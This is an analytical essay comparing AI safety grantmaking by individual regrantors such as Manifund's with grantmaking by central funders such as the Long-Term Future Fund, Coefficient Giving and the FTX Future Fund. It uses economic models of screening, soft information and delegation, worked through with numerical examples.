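# Do Decentralized Regrantors Pick Better AI Safety Grants Than Central Funders?

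## What regranting is, and what "better" grants would mean

In regranting, a donor, or a program acting for the donor, gives budgets to several people, usually specialists with other jobs, and each of them decides largely alone which grants to make. These people are called regrantors, and the grants they make from these budgets are called regrants. At a central funder, staff or a committee decide on every grant from one shared pool. Both kinds of funder support AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Both depend on deal flow, the possible grants a grantmaker hears about, and both do some vetting, which means checking a person or project before sending money. The dispute is over whether regrantors find and pick better projects than a central staff does.

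### One request, three routes

A researcher who has just finished a physics PhD might ask for $30,000 to spend a few months moving into AI safety. Such requests are common. In September 2025, Joel Becker, a regrantor who worked at the AI-testing organization METR, gave $32,000 for a three-month career transition. The grant is listed in *Where regrantors give*, the public ledger of Manifund, a funding platform that Austin Chen founded in 2023.

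To get money through a regrantor, the researcher either knows one already or posts a proposal on Manifund's site and hopes that one notices. At the launch in 2023, Manifund expected most regrants to start with a conversation. The regrantor can question the researcher, call a former supervisor, and draw on soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to write down and pass on, such as how a student works when an experiment fails. A convinced regrantor publishes the reasons for the grant and recommends a sum, without a vote by colleagues. The researcher signs a grant agreement, and staff then review the grant for legality, public benefit and fit with the charity's mission. *Process for selecting grantees*, published by Manifold for Charity, the legal entity behind the platform, sets out this order. Manifund can veto any grant but expects to defer often to the regrantor. It applies a stricter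 standard to projects that a regrantor advises, and it generally forbids regrantors to pay their own salaries. In 2023 it expected the process to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. By 2025 it could, when necessary, get money into the bank less than a week after the recommendation.

The best-documented committee in the field is the Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donations that part-time managers gave out from 2017 until the fund closed in August 2026. The researcher would have applied to it by filling in a form. One manager, the principal investigator, read the application, perhaps interviewed the applicant or called references, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average cleared a threshold. Two managers, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, described these rules in 2023 in *What Does a Marginal Grant at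 LTFF Look Like?*. The threshold was 2.5 until July of that year, when it rose to 2.9. If the investigator had given our researcher a 4 and two colleagues had each given a 2, the average would have been 2.67, which was high enough for a grant in June 2023 but not in August. A regrantor as keen as the investigator would have funded the researcher in either month.

Zhang also described applications that were close to the fund's bar. In one type, the student of a fairly prominent researcher asks for a six- to twelve-month stipend for a project that excites the mentor but not the fund's managers. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would fall a bit below the 2.5 bar. Regranting can let the mentor decide whether to fund the project.

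The committee often made decisions less collectively than the rules suggest. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund until 2023, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that by default only one manager looked at an application, with the chair as a second reviewer. Managers generally worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week. The median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, and a small number of applicants waited a very long time.

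The third source of funding is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and is by far the largest funder of AI safety. It employs full-time specialists, who usually find grants through their own research rather than through applications. Even so, a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In one case, staff took only 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute. Coefficient Giving also has an open call for training programs, events and similar projects, and promises applicants a decision within three months.

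A $30,000 request fits badly into this process. The public grant lists in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) show 232 grants worth $409 million for 2025, an average of about $1.8 million each. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) expected that if most of its grantees had applied to Open Philanthropy, they would have waited many months or heard that nobody had time to evaluate them. On 4 September 2026, Coefficient passed its career-transition program to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that it funds, so our researcher would now apply there. BlueDot's staff take 12 days on average to decide on a career-transition grant, and five on a smaller "rapid grant".

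That is close to a regrantor's pace, though the two figures cover different periods. BlueDot's runs from application to decision. Manifund's fastest figure counts only the time after a regrantor has agreed to a grant, so it leaves out the weeks that an applicant who doesn't know a regrantor may spend looking for one.

Supporters of regranting claim that regrantors hear of people whom large funders never meet, offer money before anyone applies, pay sooner, and fund risky projects that a committee would reject. Manifund also argues that regranting is easier to expand, because a growing foundation must hire, train and learn to trust new staff, whereas a regranting program can add regrantors and give bigger budgets to those who chose well. Critics reply that one person with a few spare hours does too little vetting, evaluates projects superficially and tends to favor friends. Ozzie Gooen, who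 had served on the Long-Term Future Fund, commented under Manifund's launch post that he did his best grantmaking in a team. He wanted a shared back office to investigate applicants for all regrantors, and he warned that regrantors might not spend their budgets at all.

### From the Future Fund to late 2026

Regranting came into AI safety on a large scale in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund initially invited 21 regrantors and gave them budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars to spend within about six months. It screened their recommendations mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and compliance with charity law, paid the regrantors based on the quality and volume of their grants, and kept their names private. According to Manifund, the program distributed about $100 million, and the Future Fund judged it very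 promising for finding new projects and people. The fund ended when FTX collapsed that November.

Manifund revived the idea in 2023 at a fiftieth of the size. Its first 14 regrantors each had between $50,000 and $400,000 to give, mostly from one anonymous donor, and it has run a program every year since. By July 2026 it had recorded 331 regrants worth $5.1 million, or about $15,000 each. Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone, about 69 times Manifund's total.

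| Funder | Who chooses | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (technical AI safety, security, fieldbuilding) | Program staff | $351M | over $1B expected |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Part-time recommenders | $34M, 88 grants | about $64M |
| Manifund's regranting program | Individual regrantors | $2.0M, 146 grants (April 2025 to June 2026) | no funded cohort listed by 1 November |
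| Long-Term Future Fund, then Transformative AI Fund | Part-time managers, then full-time staff | $1.2M, 20 grants | about $4M expected |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, also lets individuals make grants at their own discretion, as Manifund does. Around 40 people can each make speculation grants, which are early grants that a later funding round may repay if it chooses the same project. Their combined budget is about $20 million, ten times what Manifund's regrantors gave in their last full cycle.

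Manifund's own 2026 program had no confirmed money in the autumn. In August, Manifund asked donors for at least $2 million, and preferably $5 million. A month later, Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* named dozens of people who would each receive $50,000 if Manifund raised the $2 million. Manifund's funder bulletin, updated on 1 November, doesn't mention a funded cohort. Smaller efforts were running in the meantime. Marcus Abramovitch, one of the regrantors, leads a $500,000 call for proposals named the Falcon Fund, and Manifund's *Find funding fast* describes ten $10,000 grants by Leo Gao, who asked for ideas that other funders might hesitate to support.

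The Long-Term Future Fund closed in the same month as Manifund's appeal. It had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, many of them the first money a project received. Parikh, who led the fund at the end, explained the decision in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*: other grantmakers had built high-volume programs, the managers thought their other work was more valuable, and unusual grants, such as those to individuals or for-profit companies, created legal trouble for the charity that housed the fund. About $2.8 million of the remaining $3.7 million goes to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding round. The other $0.9 million went to seed a successor.

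That successor, the Transformative AI Fund, is based on a different view of who should choose grants. Parikh argued that full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep views of a field because they spend little time working in it. His fund had relied on people who worked in the field full-time and made grants on the side. EA Funds, which runs the new fund, put a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, in charge and began hiring a full-time colleague, partly to answer applicants reliably. Bergal's account supports that choice, since she attributed the old fund's delays to managers having other jobs. Regranting takes Parikh's approach further. The new fund had published no grants by 1 November 2026, and its stated response time was six to eight weeks.

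All these funders are preparing for much more money from people who have grown rich at Anthropic and OpenAI. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, across all causes. Coefficient Giving is also planning for an increase, but calls its size and timing unclear. Manifund hopes that AI company employees will pay for part of their own regranting budgets, and in August 2026 it opened a self-funded option to anyone with at least $50,000 to give. Self-funded regrantors are donors who choose their own grants and use Manifund to handle the contracts and bank transfers, so good results from them would be little evidence that donors should let someone else choose.

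### Better in what sense

One can judge a grant by what the grantmaker knew at the time or by its results. Results in this field are very noisy. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing and an occasional big success to make up for the rest. Call a grant a hit if its results are far above the typical grant's, and suppose that an average grantmaker gets one hit in fifty grants, while one who is twice as good gets one in twenty-five. Ten grants are too few to distinguish them, because the average grantmaker will have no hits 82 percent of the time and the better one will have none 66 percent of the time.

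The average grant also differs from the marginal grant, which is the one an additional dollar would fund. Zhang and Parikh warned donors about this in 2023, using invented but representative cases. With only $100,000 to spend in six months, their fund would have paid $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science graduate to study how advanced models fail. With $10 million, it would also have paid $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the fund's managers did not find particularly impactful. Manifund's favorite argument is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000. This is a claim about marginal grants, so it could be true even if the professional's average grant were far better.

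Grants also take staff time, which Coefficient Giving names as the main limit on its work. If an investigation takes ten hours whatever the grant's size, and a $3 million grant does a tenth as much good per dollar as a $30,000 one, the larger grant still does ten times as much good per hour of staff time. A foundation short of staff can therefore be right to turn down the grant that does the most good per dollar. Regrantors' time is limited too. Manifund's first regrantors were volunteers, so the program didn't pay for their time, but Manifund would like at least five hours a month from people whose day job may be running a safety team.

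Funders differ in whether they judge their grants by the successes they produce or the harms they avoid. A system that lets any single enthusiast approve a grant will fund more projects that should have been refused (false acceptances) and refuse fewer that deserved money (false rejections). How much that matters depends on whether a bad grant merely wastes $30,000 or does damage, and grantmakers disagree about this in individual cases. Parikh remarked in 2023 that quite a few grants that looked marginal to some managers looked harmful to others, particularly the more experienced ones.

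Counterfactual impact is the difference a grant made compared with what would have happened without it, and accounting for it can reverse a ranking of funders. Suppose two funders each make ten grants of $30,000, and we score each project's value in arbitrary units.

| | Funder A | Funder B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each project | 10 | 6 |
| Projects that another funder would have paid for anyway | 8 | 2 |
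| Total value | 100 | 60 |
| Value of projects that would otherwise have had no money | 20 | 48 |

A wins on value per dollar and B on counterfactual impact. But the counterfactual figures need a correction, because other funders can spend the money they save on other projects. If their next-best projects are worth *v* each, A's full impact is 20 + 8*v* and B's is 48 + 2*v*, so B stays ahead only if *v* is below about 4.7. Comparing their counterfactual impact therefore requires knowing how good the other funders' marginal grants are. Manifund does consider what other funders would pay for. In 2025 it told regrantors that its donors were not keen to fund what Open Philanthropy would have funded anyway, and it mostly avoided inviting people who already had easy access to money.

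By any measure, a good record can come from the person choosing grants or from the system around that person. Adam Gleave, who heads the research organization FAR.AI, was a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund and later a regrantor at Manifund. If his regrants turned out better than the grants he had backed at the fund, his judgment could hardly be the reason, since he chose both. Bergal pointed out that a regrantor opts in to the grants that seem most exciting, while a manager has to work through whatever arrives. The regrantor's budget may also be so small that it covers only favorites, and the money may arrive before the researcher gives up and takes a safer job. Regrantors' records also leave out the good grants they miss. Bergal guessed that if her fund became a set of regrantors, it would miss a number of good grants that came in through the application form.

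Regranting also still requires a central decision about who the regrantors will be. Manifund calls this the most important decision that it and its donors face. For 2026 it wanted to include professional grantmakers from Coefficient and other large funders, reasoning that they come across grants too small or too odd for their employers. These grantmakers would apply the same judgment as regrantors that they apply in their jobs, but under different rules.

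## What formal models predict about individual and central choice

Economists were studying rules of this kind decades before anyone regranted money for AI safety. They wrote about firms and banks, but the people in their models accept or reject projects of uncertain value, as grantmakers do. The models can't determine who picks better grants, but they show which facts the answer depends on, and funders rarely mention some of those facts when they argue about regranting.

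### Two screeners and a hundred applicants

Everyone who judges projects makes mistakes, and Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, modeled how an organization's structure combines those mistakes. In what they called a polyarchy, several people can each approve a project alone, and a project that one person rejects can go to another. In a hierarchy, a lower office forwards the projects it likes to a higher office, which chooses among them, so a project needs approval from both. Regranting resembles a polyarchy, while a foundation whose investigators must convince a superior resembles a hierarchy.

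Suppose 100 researchers ask for money and 20 of them have good projects. Two people screen the requests, and each independently accepts a good project with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.2. If each screener accepts a project with probability *p*, the polyarchy, which needs one acceptance, funds it with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*, and the hierarchy, which needs two, funds it with probability *p*².

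| Rule | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either screener can approve | 18.2 | 28.8 | 170 |
| One screener decides alone | 14 | 16 | 100 |
| Both screeners must agree | 9.8 | 3.2 | 130 |

Independent approval funds 8.4 more good projects than joint approval, but also 25.6 more bad ones. If a good grant does net good worth ten times its cost and a bad grant only wastes its money, independent approval is clearly better, with a net value of 153 times the cost of a grant, against 95 for joint approval. With good grants still worth that much, joint approval is better only if the average bad grant's total harm exceeds about 3.3 times its cost, meaning that it wastes the money and also does damage worth more than about 2.3 times that amount. A single screener is never the best choice, because reviewing rejected projects again gives better results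 below that threshold and reviewing accepted ones again does so above it.

The two structures treat 66 of the 100 applicants the same way. They differ on the other 34, whom one screener likes and the other doesn't, and about a quarter of these have good projects. Sah and Stiglitz explained in the 1985 version of their paper that the choice between the structures depends on whether projects with mixed reviews are worth funding on average. A funder that kept its reviewers' scores could check this by following up on the applicants who divided them.

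The result depends heavily on the share of applicants with good projects. If half had good projects, independent approval would do better until the loss from a bad grant reached about 13. If only 5% did, it would do worse once that loss reached 0.7, so it would do worse even if bad grants merely wasted money. On these assumptions, independent approval suits people who hear mostly about good projects better than it suits an open application form.

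### A fixed budget, and screeners who think alike

In the example, independent approval also costs far more. It funds 47 projects at $30,000 each, a total of $1.41 million, while joint approval funds 13 for $390,000. If two regrantors had only $390,000, kept their standards, and funded applicants in the order they came until the money ran out, they would fund about five good projects, roughly half as many as joint approval would.

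Sensible regrantors would become stricter. Sah and Stiglitz showed that they should, even with unlimited money, because nobody rechecks their approvals and some of the projects they see have already failed elsewhere. Stricter standards can reverse the earlier conclusion about the quality of the pool. In one case that Sah and Stiglitz worked out, where a good project gains exactly what a bad one loses and every screener chooses the best standard for the structure, independent approval does better when fewer than half the projects are good.

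To see how far stricter standards would close the gap in our example, suppose each screener scores every project, and the scores of good and bad projects follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to produce the 70 and 20 percent above. Each structure then adjusts its passing score until it funds exactly 13 projects.

| Rule, with money for 13 grants | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded |
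|---|---|---|
| Either screener can approve | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Both screeners must agree | 9.8 | 3.2 |
| The average of the two scores must pass | 10.5 | 2.5 |

Almost all of the hierarchy's advantage is gone. With money for 47 grants, the hierarchy has to relax its standards instead, and then funds 18.0 good projects to the polyarchy's 18.2. So most of the difference in the first table came from how many projects each structure funded, and very little from who could approve them. Differences in results between a generous regrantor and a strict committee may likewise come mostly from their standards.

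Averaging does best because it takes account of how strongly each person feels. The Long-Term Future Fund averaged scores whenever several managers scored an application. Averaging takes 200 reviews, since both people must score every application. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) treats the best committee size as a balance between better decisions and the cost of extra evaluation. For $30,000 grants, that cost can be a large part of the total.

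All these figures assume that the screeners err independently, but grantmakers in AI safety read the same papers and ask the same people for advice. If the second screener repeats the first one's verdict half the time, then with the original standards, independent approval funds 16.1 good and 22.4 bad projects, and joint approval funds 11.9 good and 9.6 bad ones. The gap between the two structures is half as large, but the break-even cost of a bad grant stays at 3.3. If the two screeners always agreed, the second would add nothing, and both structures would fund the same 14 good and 16 bad projects.

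Regrantors can lose their independence by following one another's decisions. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave money to Timaeus, a new research group, and two other regrantors, Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd, added money because he had endorsed it. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* presents this as a benefit of having a community of regrantors, and deferring to someone who knows more can be wise. But when three regrantors back a grant this way, their support reflects little more than one independent judgment. The other two might also have been less willing to fund a researcher Hubinger had turned down, which would have made the second chance that makes polyarchies attractive less useful.

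### Knowledge that is hard to pass on

The models so far assume that everyone is equally well informed. The main argument for regranting is that they aren't, and its classic source is Hayek's (1945) attack on central economic planning, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Hayek pointed out that besides scientific knowledge there is knowledge of particular times and places, such as knowing of an idle machine or of "somebody's skill which could be better utilized". Nobody can send such knowledge to a central board as statistics, because statistics lump together cases whose differences may determine the right decision. A regrantor who knows that a gifted student is about to give up on research and take a job in finance has this kind of knowledge.

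Hayek accepted that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, though someone would have to choose them. AI safety grantmaking requires both scientific knowledge and local knowledge, such as whether a particular student has stamina. A regrantor can be right about the student but wrong about the value of the student's research agenda, which a specialist at a foundation may judge better.

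The person on the spot also needs to know what is going on elsewhere. Hayek wrote that market prices provide this information, so people who use tin need to know only that it costs more, not why it has become scarce. Grants have no prices, so a regrantor with $50,000 has no such signal of whether another regrantor is turning away something better. Public grant ledgers and published thresholds, such as the Long-Term Future Fund's 2.5, provide a little of this information, but they are a poor substitute for a price that everyone has to pay.

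A central funder could phone the student's mentor and ask. Hayek thought local knowledge could be used either by leaving the decision to the person who has it or by securing that person's active cooperation. But cooperation may fall short. In *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (2002), the economist Jeremy Stein argued that when information is soft, people gather less of it if they can't count on having money to act on it.

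The version that Stein circulated in 2000 gives the example of a loan officer in Little Rock who could spend weeks learning which local business owners are honest and careful. If he runs his own small bank, he can lend based on what he learns. In a large bank, headquarters may decide that prospects look better in Tulsa and cut the money for Little Rock. His work is then wasted because he can't prove that his borrowers are trustworthy. He can foresee this, so he puts less work into learning about them.

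In the model, a firm has four units of money and two branches, each with two possible projects. Every project has an even chance of being good. Suppose a good project returns 10 with one unit of money and 18 with two, and a bad one returns 4 with one unit. If each branch has two units and the managers don't know which projects are good, they give every project one unit, and the firm can expect a total of 28. If the managers find out which projects are good, a manager with one good and one bad project puts both units into the good one, and the expected total rises to 32. A chief executive who knew which projects were good and could also move money between branches could expect 33.

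Local research is therefore worth 4 here, and the freedom to move money adds 1. Other returns give the same four-to-one ratio, as long as they satisfy Stein's assumptions that a second unit adds less than the first and that moving money from a bad project to a good one still raises the total return. If a chief executive's power to reallocate discourages managers from investigating, the loss can easily exceed what that power adds. The ratio depends on the projects being independent. If all the good projects tended to appear in one branch at the same time, the ability to move money there would matter much more. Fixed regranting budgets also limit moving money to where the good projects are, and one regrantor may meet five excellent people in a month when another meets none. Manifund can reduce this problem by adding to the budgets of regrantors who find good grants.

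Stein's result reverses when information is hard, meaning that a superior can verify it. Managers who can prove their case win a bigger share of the budget, so they investigate more than they would if their money were guaranteed. They may even spend time on reports that would be better spent getting to know borrowers. This suggests a division of labor between foundations and regrantors. An established organization has accounts, publications and former funders, so it can put its case on paper for a foundation to compare with others. The regrantor's advantage should be greatest with applicants who can't do this, such as a student with no record.

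Researchers have found this pattern in banks. In *Incomplete Contracts and the Role of Small Firms*, Stein (2015) cited work by Jose Liberti and Atif Mian on a single bank, where decisions on loan applications sent further up for approval depended less on credit officers' personal assessments and more on objective data. He also cited evidence that small banks owned by large holding companies behave much like independent small banks, so people can have real discretion inside a bigger organization. However, Stein doubted that top managers could convincingly promise never to take the money back. A foundation has this problem when it tells an outside adviser "we usually follow your recommendations," and giving the adviser a budget makes the promise believable.

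These results may not apply to regrantors. Stein's managers want to control as much successful investment as possible, so a guaranteed budget motivates them. But it doesn't give busy regrantors more hours, and some mentors would investigate a promising student thoroughly even without one, to help a committee or the student.

### Delegating to someone with other aims

Regrantors' goals may also differ from the donor's. They may favor a particular research agenda or want to fund a friend. Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. A principal (here, the donor) can keep the right to decide or give it to an agent (here, the regrantor). The harder either one looks, the more likely they are to find out which projects are worthwhile. An agent whom the principal might overrule looks less hard, so delegation increases the agent's initiative but reduces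 the principal's control.

The donor gets a payoff of 1 from its own favorite project and a share *a* of that from the regrantor's favorite. The donor is well informed with probability *E*, and the regrantor with probability *e*. If the donor keeps control, its expected payoff is *E* + (1 − *E*)*ea*, because it follows the regrantor's advice only when it knows nothing itself. If it delegates, its expected payoff is *ea* + (1 − *e*)*E*.

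Suppose that *E* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.4 when the donor keeps control. Under delegation the regrantor works harder and the donor puts in less effort, so *e* rises to 0.7 and *E* falls to 0.1. If the regrantor's favorite gives the donor 80 percent of what it could have had (*a* = 0.8), delegation yields 0.59 and control yields 0.52. If it gives only half, delegation yields 0.38 and control yields 0.44. The two yield the same when *a* is about 0.64. These figures leave out the time that delegation saves the donor. A donor can therefore gain from a regrantor whose aims differ somewhat from its own, provided the regrantor learns more when given the money.

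Aghion and Tirole concluded that principals should keep the decisions they are well informed about and be more willing to delegate decisions that matter little to them. For a large foundation, that would mean deciding on big grants to organizations it knows and letting others choose the small ones. They also distinguished the formal right to decide from real control. An overloaded superior ends up approving whatever well-informed subordinates propose, so a funder can be formally centralized while individuals make most of its choices.

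They also argue that subordinates whose aims differ from the boss's may hold back information, since a better-informed boss is more likely to overrule them. An agent who can't be overruled has no such reason to withhold it. On this view, a regrantor with a secure budget might write more candidly about a grant's weaknesses than an investigator who needs a colleague's approval. Manifund's regrantors publish their reasons, but Manifund requires them to, so this is weak evidence for the theory.

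The screening example can also include favoritism. Suppose a regrantor knows all 100 applicants and can tell good projects from bad ones better than a stranger can. If the regrantor accepted bad projects at the same 20 percent rate as a stranger, this knowledge might raise the share of good projects accepted from 70 percent to 83 percent. But the regrantor likes the applicants and sets a lower bar for them, so 90 percent of the good projects and 30 percent of the bad ones are accepted. These percentages are invented, but experiments on closeness and judgment in other fields give some idea of the real ones.

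| Who decides | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 14 | 16 |
| An acquaintance with a stranger's strictness | 16.7 | 16 |
| An acquaintance with a lower bar | 18 | 24 |

If a good grant is still worth 10, the lenient acquaintance chooses better than a stranger when the harm from a bad grant is below 5, and better than two strangers who must agree when it is below about 3.9. But the acquaintance would do better by being stricter once the harm exceeds about 1.7. Critics are therefore right that friendship makes the grants worse when the harm is between 1.7 and 5, though the friend still chooses better than a stranger would, as supporters claim. Banning grants to acquaintances would remove the leniency but also lose the knowledge. A rule that made regrantors stricter with people they know, such as requiring a second opinion, might keep most of that knowledge.

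Leniency toward acquaintances does more harm when the budget is limited, because funding an acquaintance's weak project takes money from another applicant. If the regrantor doesn't know all the applicants, that other applicant may be a stranger with a better project.

### The first $100,000

Similar arithmetic applies to Manifund's claim that the first $100,000 many people give away is better spent than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Manifund argues that any one grantmaker's networks, location and expertise limit which opportunities they can notice, while many people outside foundations are well placed to notice a few good ones.

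Suppose that a foundation hears of 1,000 proposals and funds the best 200, so its last grant goes to a proposal at the 80th percentile. A regrantor hears of 30 proposals that are just as good on average. The regrantor makes grants of $30,000, so the first $100,000 pays for three. The regrantor's top three proposals will fall, on average, at about the 97th, 94th and 90th percentiles. If the two judge equally well, all three are better than the foundation's last grant. If quality follows a bell curve, the three grants still beat the foundation's last one on average when the regrantor's scores correlate half as strongly with true quality as the foundation's do.

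If the foundation instead funds only the best 20 of its 1,000 proposals, its last grant is at the 98th percentile, slightly above the regrantor's typical first choice and well above the second and third. The claim is therefore plausible for a foundation that funds one proposal in five but doubtful for one that funds one in fifty. It also depends on whether the foundation is short of money or staff. A foundation short of staff might leave an additional $100,000 unspent for now, and a regrantor could easily do better than that.

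The example also assumes that the regrantor's 30 proposals are not among the foundation's 1,000. If they were, the foundation would already be funding those at the 97th, 94th and 90th percentiles, and the regrantor would mainly be saving it money. So Manifund needs regrantors who see proposals the foundation doesn't, however many they review.

Returns also fall as a regrantor makes more grants. In the example, the regrantor's sixth grant is about as good as the foundation's last one and the seventh is worse, so the regrantor's advantage is gone after about $180,000. After his first round of regranting, Joel Becker worried about this. He expected returns to fall faster for a single regrantor than for a central funder, because one person hears of few opportunities and the early grants therefore look unusually strong. He was much less worried that each new regrantor would be worse than the last,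 which is an argument for adding regrantors rather than giving each one more money.

Manifund's budgets only partly follow that advice. In 2025 its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, an average of about $154,000 each, which is well past the first $100,000. If it raised $5 million for 2026, Manifund might start 15 proven regrantors on $200,000 each and 20 others on $50,000, putting three quarters of the starting money in the larger budgets. Manifund's slogan supports the $50,000 budgets, but the $200,000 ones need another justification, such as evidence that these 15 people choose exceptionally well or hear of far more than 30 projects.

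Such evidence is hard to get. Sah and Stiglitz noted that when several units do the same job, one can reward them based on relative performance, and Manifund plans to do something similar with its top-ups. But a handful of grants per regrantor is too few to tell skill from luck.

The remaining premise is that regrantors' judgment is roughly comparable. One participant disputed this in a June 2022 Effective Altruism Forum debate about whether people should just give money to capable friends, arguing that full-time grantmakers see many more options and so have a better idea of what a good one looks like. Someone who has seen 30 proposals can rank them but may not know whether the best would impress a person who has seen 1,000. In the example, the regrantor spends the whole $100,000 regardless, so if the 30 are a poor batch, the money goes to poor projects. The participant also thought that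 anyone excited about a project should first send it to an existing fund, since a rejection might reveal something they had missed.

Another participant replied that a person's single best opportunity in several years should beat a grantmaker's hundredth best, unless the person's network was less than a hundredth the size of the grantmaker's. This argument uses the same logic as the percentiles above, and it holds if the two networks are equally good and the person can recognize the best opportunity. The critic of individual giving accepted that regrantors make more sense where there are too many applicants for the available grantmakers, and where past results offer little guidance. The debate was mainly about animal welfare, but both conditions fit AI safety better, since its largest funder is short of staff and few of its projects have measurable results.

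### One yes among many

A grant can do more harm than the loss of the money spent on it. Even a small one might pay for the publication of a dangerous technique, or for a campaign that turns officials against AI safety. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examined what happens when any one of several well-meaning people can go ahead with such a project. If each has an independent probability *p* of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* people will go ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, much as the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win an auction and overpay.

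In their main example, the project's true value is −1 and people's estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16 percent chance of approving it. With four people, the chance that at least one approves it is about 50 percent. With 14, the number of regrantors in Manifund's first program, it would be 91 percent. That assumes all 14 consider the project, but many regrantors never see a given proposal. Shared opinions would also lower the figure.

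Bostrom and colleagues suggested that people in this position should share their information, defer to one another, or ask for more before acting. If projects are as likely to be good as bad and vary in value about as much as the estimates err, two people who act independently should each go ahead only when their estimate is above 0.54, and four people only when it is above 1. Sah and Stiglitz gave the same advice to screeners in a polyarchy. The opposite problem arises when every member of a group has a veto, because the most pessimistic member decides and the group turns down too many good projects.

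*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong essay, disputes that the curse is a reason for more caution. It lists people who did great good by acting against prevailing opinion, including Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. It also quotes Bostrom and colleagues' concession that a general rule of conformity might not have had a net positive effect on history. Conformity, loyalty and fear of punishment already hold people back, so some excess boldness may correct for them. However, the essay lists only successes, and commenters objected that modern technologies can do irreversible damage.

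Most regrants pay for a few months of salary or research and could do little harm. A regranting program can keep a central veto for the exceptions, as Manifund does. If staff also checked the −1 project in the example, and were as fallible as the regrantors but made independent errors, its chance of being funded by a group of 14 would fall from 91 percent to about 14 percent. The same check would also stop 16 percent of projects whose true value was +1, which is a reason to use it only on grants that could realistically do serious harm.

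## The Future Fund's comparison of its own programs in 2022

The FTX Future Fund kept a central veto of this kind when it began regranting in 2022. It also seems to be the only funder that has run regranting, an open call and staff grantmaking at the same time and published figures for all three. In *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, Nick Beckstead and colleagues (2022) reported the results up to mid-June, less than four months after the fund opened.

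### Three programs side by side

In early April the fund expanded its small February pilot to more than 100 regrantors, gave them budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars, and set aside more than $100 million for them to spend by the end of September. Staff checked each regrant for harm and conflicts of interest, and considered its effects on effective altruism, the movement that the fund and many of its grantees came from. They usually approved regrants within 72 hours. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a Berkeley law student, and proposed a grant for Leach to work full-time on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to choose it over an offer from a law firm.

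Staff-proposed grants went through more reviewers than regrants did. In *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (2022), Beckstead wrote that a second staff member had to endorse a typical grant before someone else gave the final approval, and technical experts also reviewed it where relevant. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the staff worked as a hierarchy, while a regrant needed one enthusiast and no serious objection.

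Part of the regrantors' pay depended on whether the fund itself later supported the projects they had started.

More than 60 other people became "grant recommenders". They had no budgets, but staff gave their suggestions some deference. The fund assigned people to the two roles partly at random, so comparing the groups could have shown whether having a budget makes people look harder for good projects, as the models of Stein and of Aghion and Tirole predict. But the fund published no separate results for recommenders. Beckstead had described the randomization as a way to make the program fairer and selection less of a judgment on people.

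The open call ran for three weeks from February 28 and drew more than 1,700 applications, each reviewed by two people. First reviewers gave at least six points out of ten to 20 percent of the applications, and the fund financed 18 percent of those, or about 61 projects. Only about eight of the 69 projects it funded had started with a lower score, so applications that the first reviewer scored below six were nearly always rejected, despite the second review.

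The third program was the simplest. Staff made 25 grants to projects that they had come across themselves and thought were good ideas.

### Where the money went

| | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and investments | 168 | 69 | 25 |
| Total | $31M | $27M | $73M |
| Average size | $185,000 | $391,000 | $2.9M |
| Under $50,000 | 110 grants, $2M | 6 grants, under $1M | 3 grants, under $1M |
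| $500,000 or more | 11 grants, $23M | 14 grants, $15M | 16 grants, $71M |
| AI | 60 grants, $11M | 15 grants, $5M | 1 grant, $5M |
| Biosecurity and disaster recovery | 11 grants, $1M | 16 grants, $12M | 3 grants, $18M |

Most regrants were small, but eleven large ones accounted for $23 million of the $31 million. In AI, one $5 million grant to Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant called Elicit, made up nearly half of the AI total, and the other 59 grants averaged about $100,000. Any judgment of what regranting achieved per dollar would therefore depend mostly on about a dozen decisions.

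Regrantors made 110 of the 119 grants below $50,000. More than 20 of these gave promising university students between $3,000 and $20,000 for a summer of research or study, mostly in AI safety. The number of small grants is the clearest difference between the programs because it can be counted without judging the grants' quality. The fund's advertising may explain part of the difference, though, since the open call asked for ambitious projects that could grow very large.

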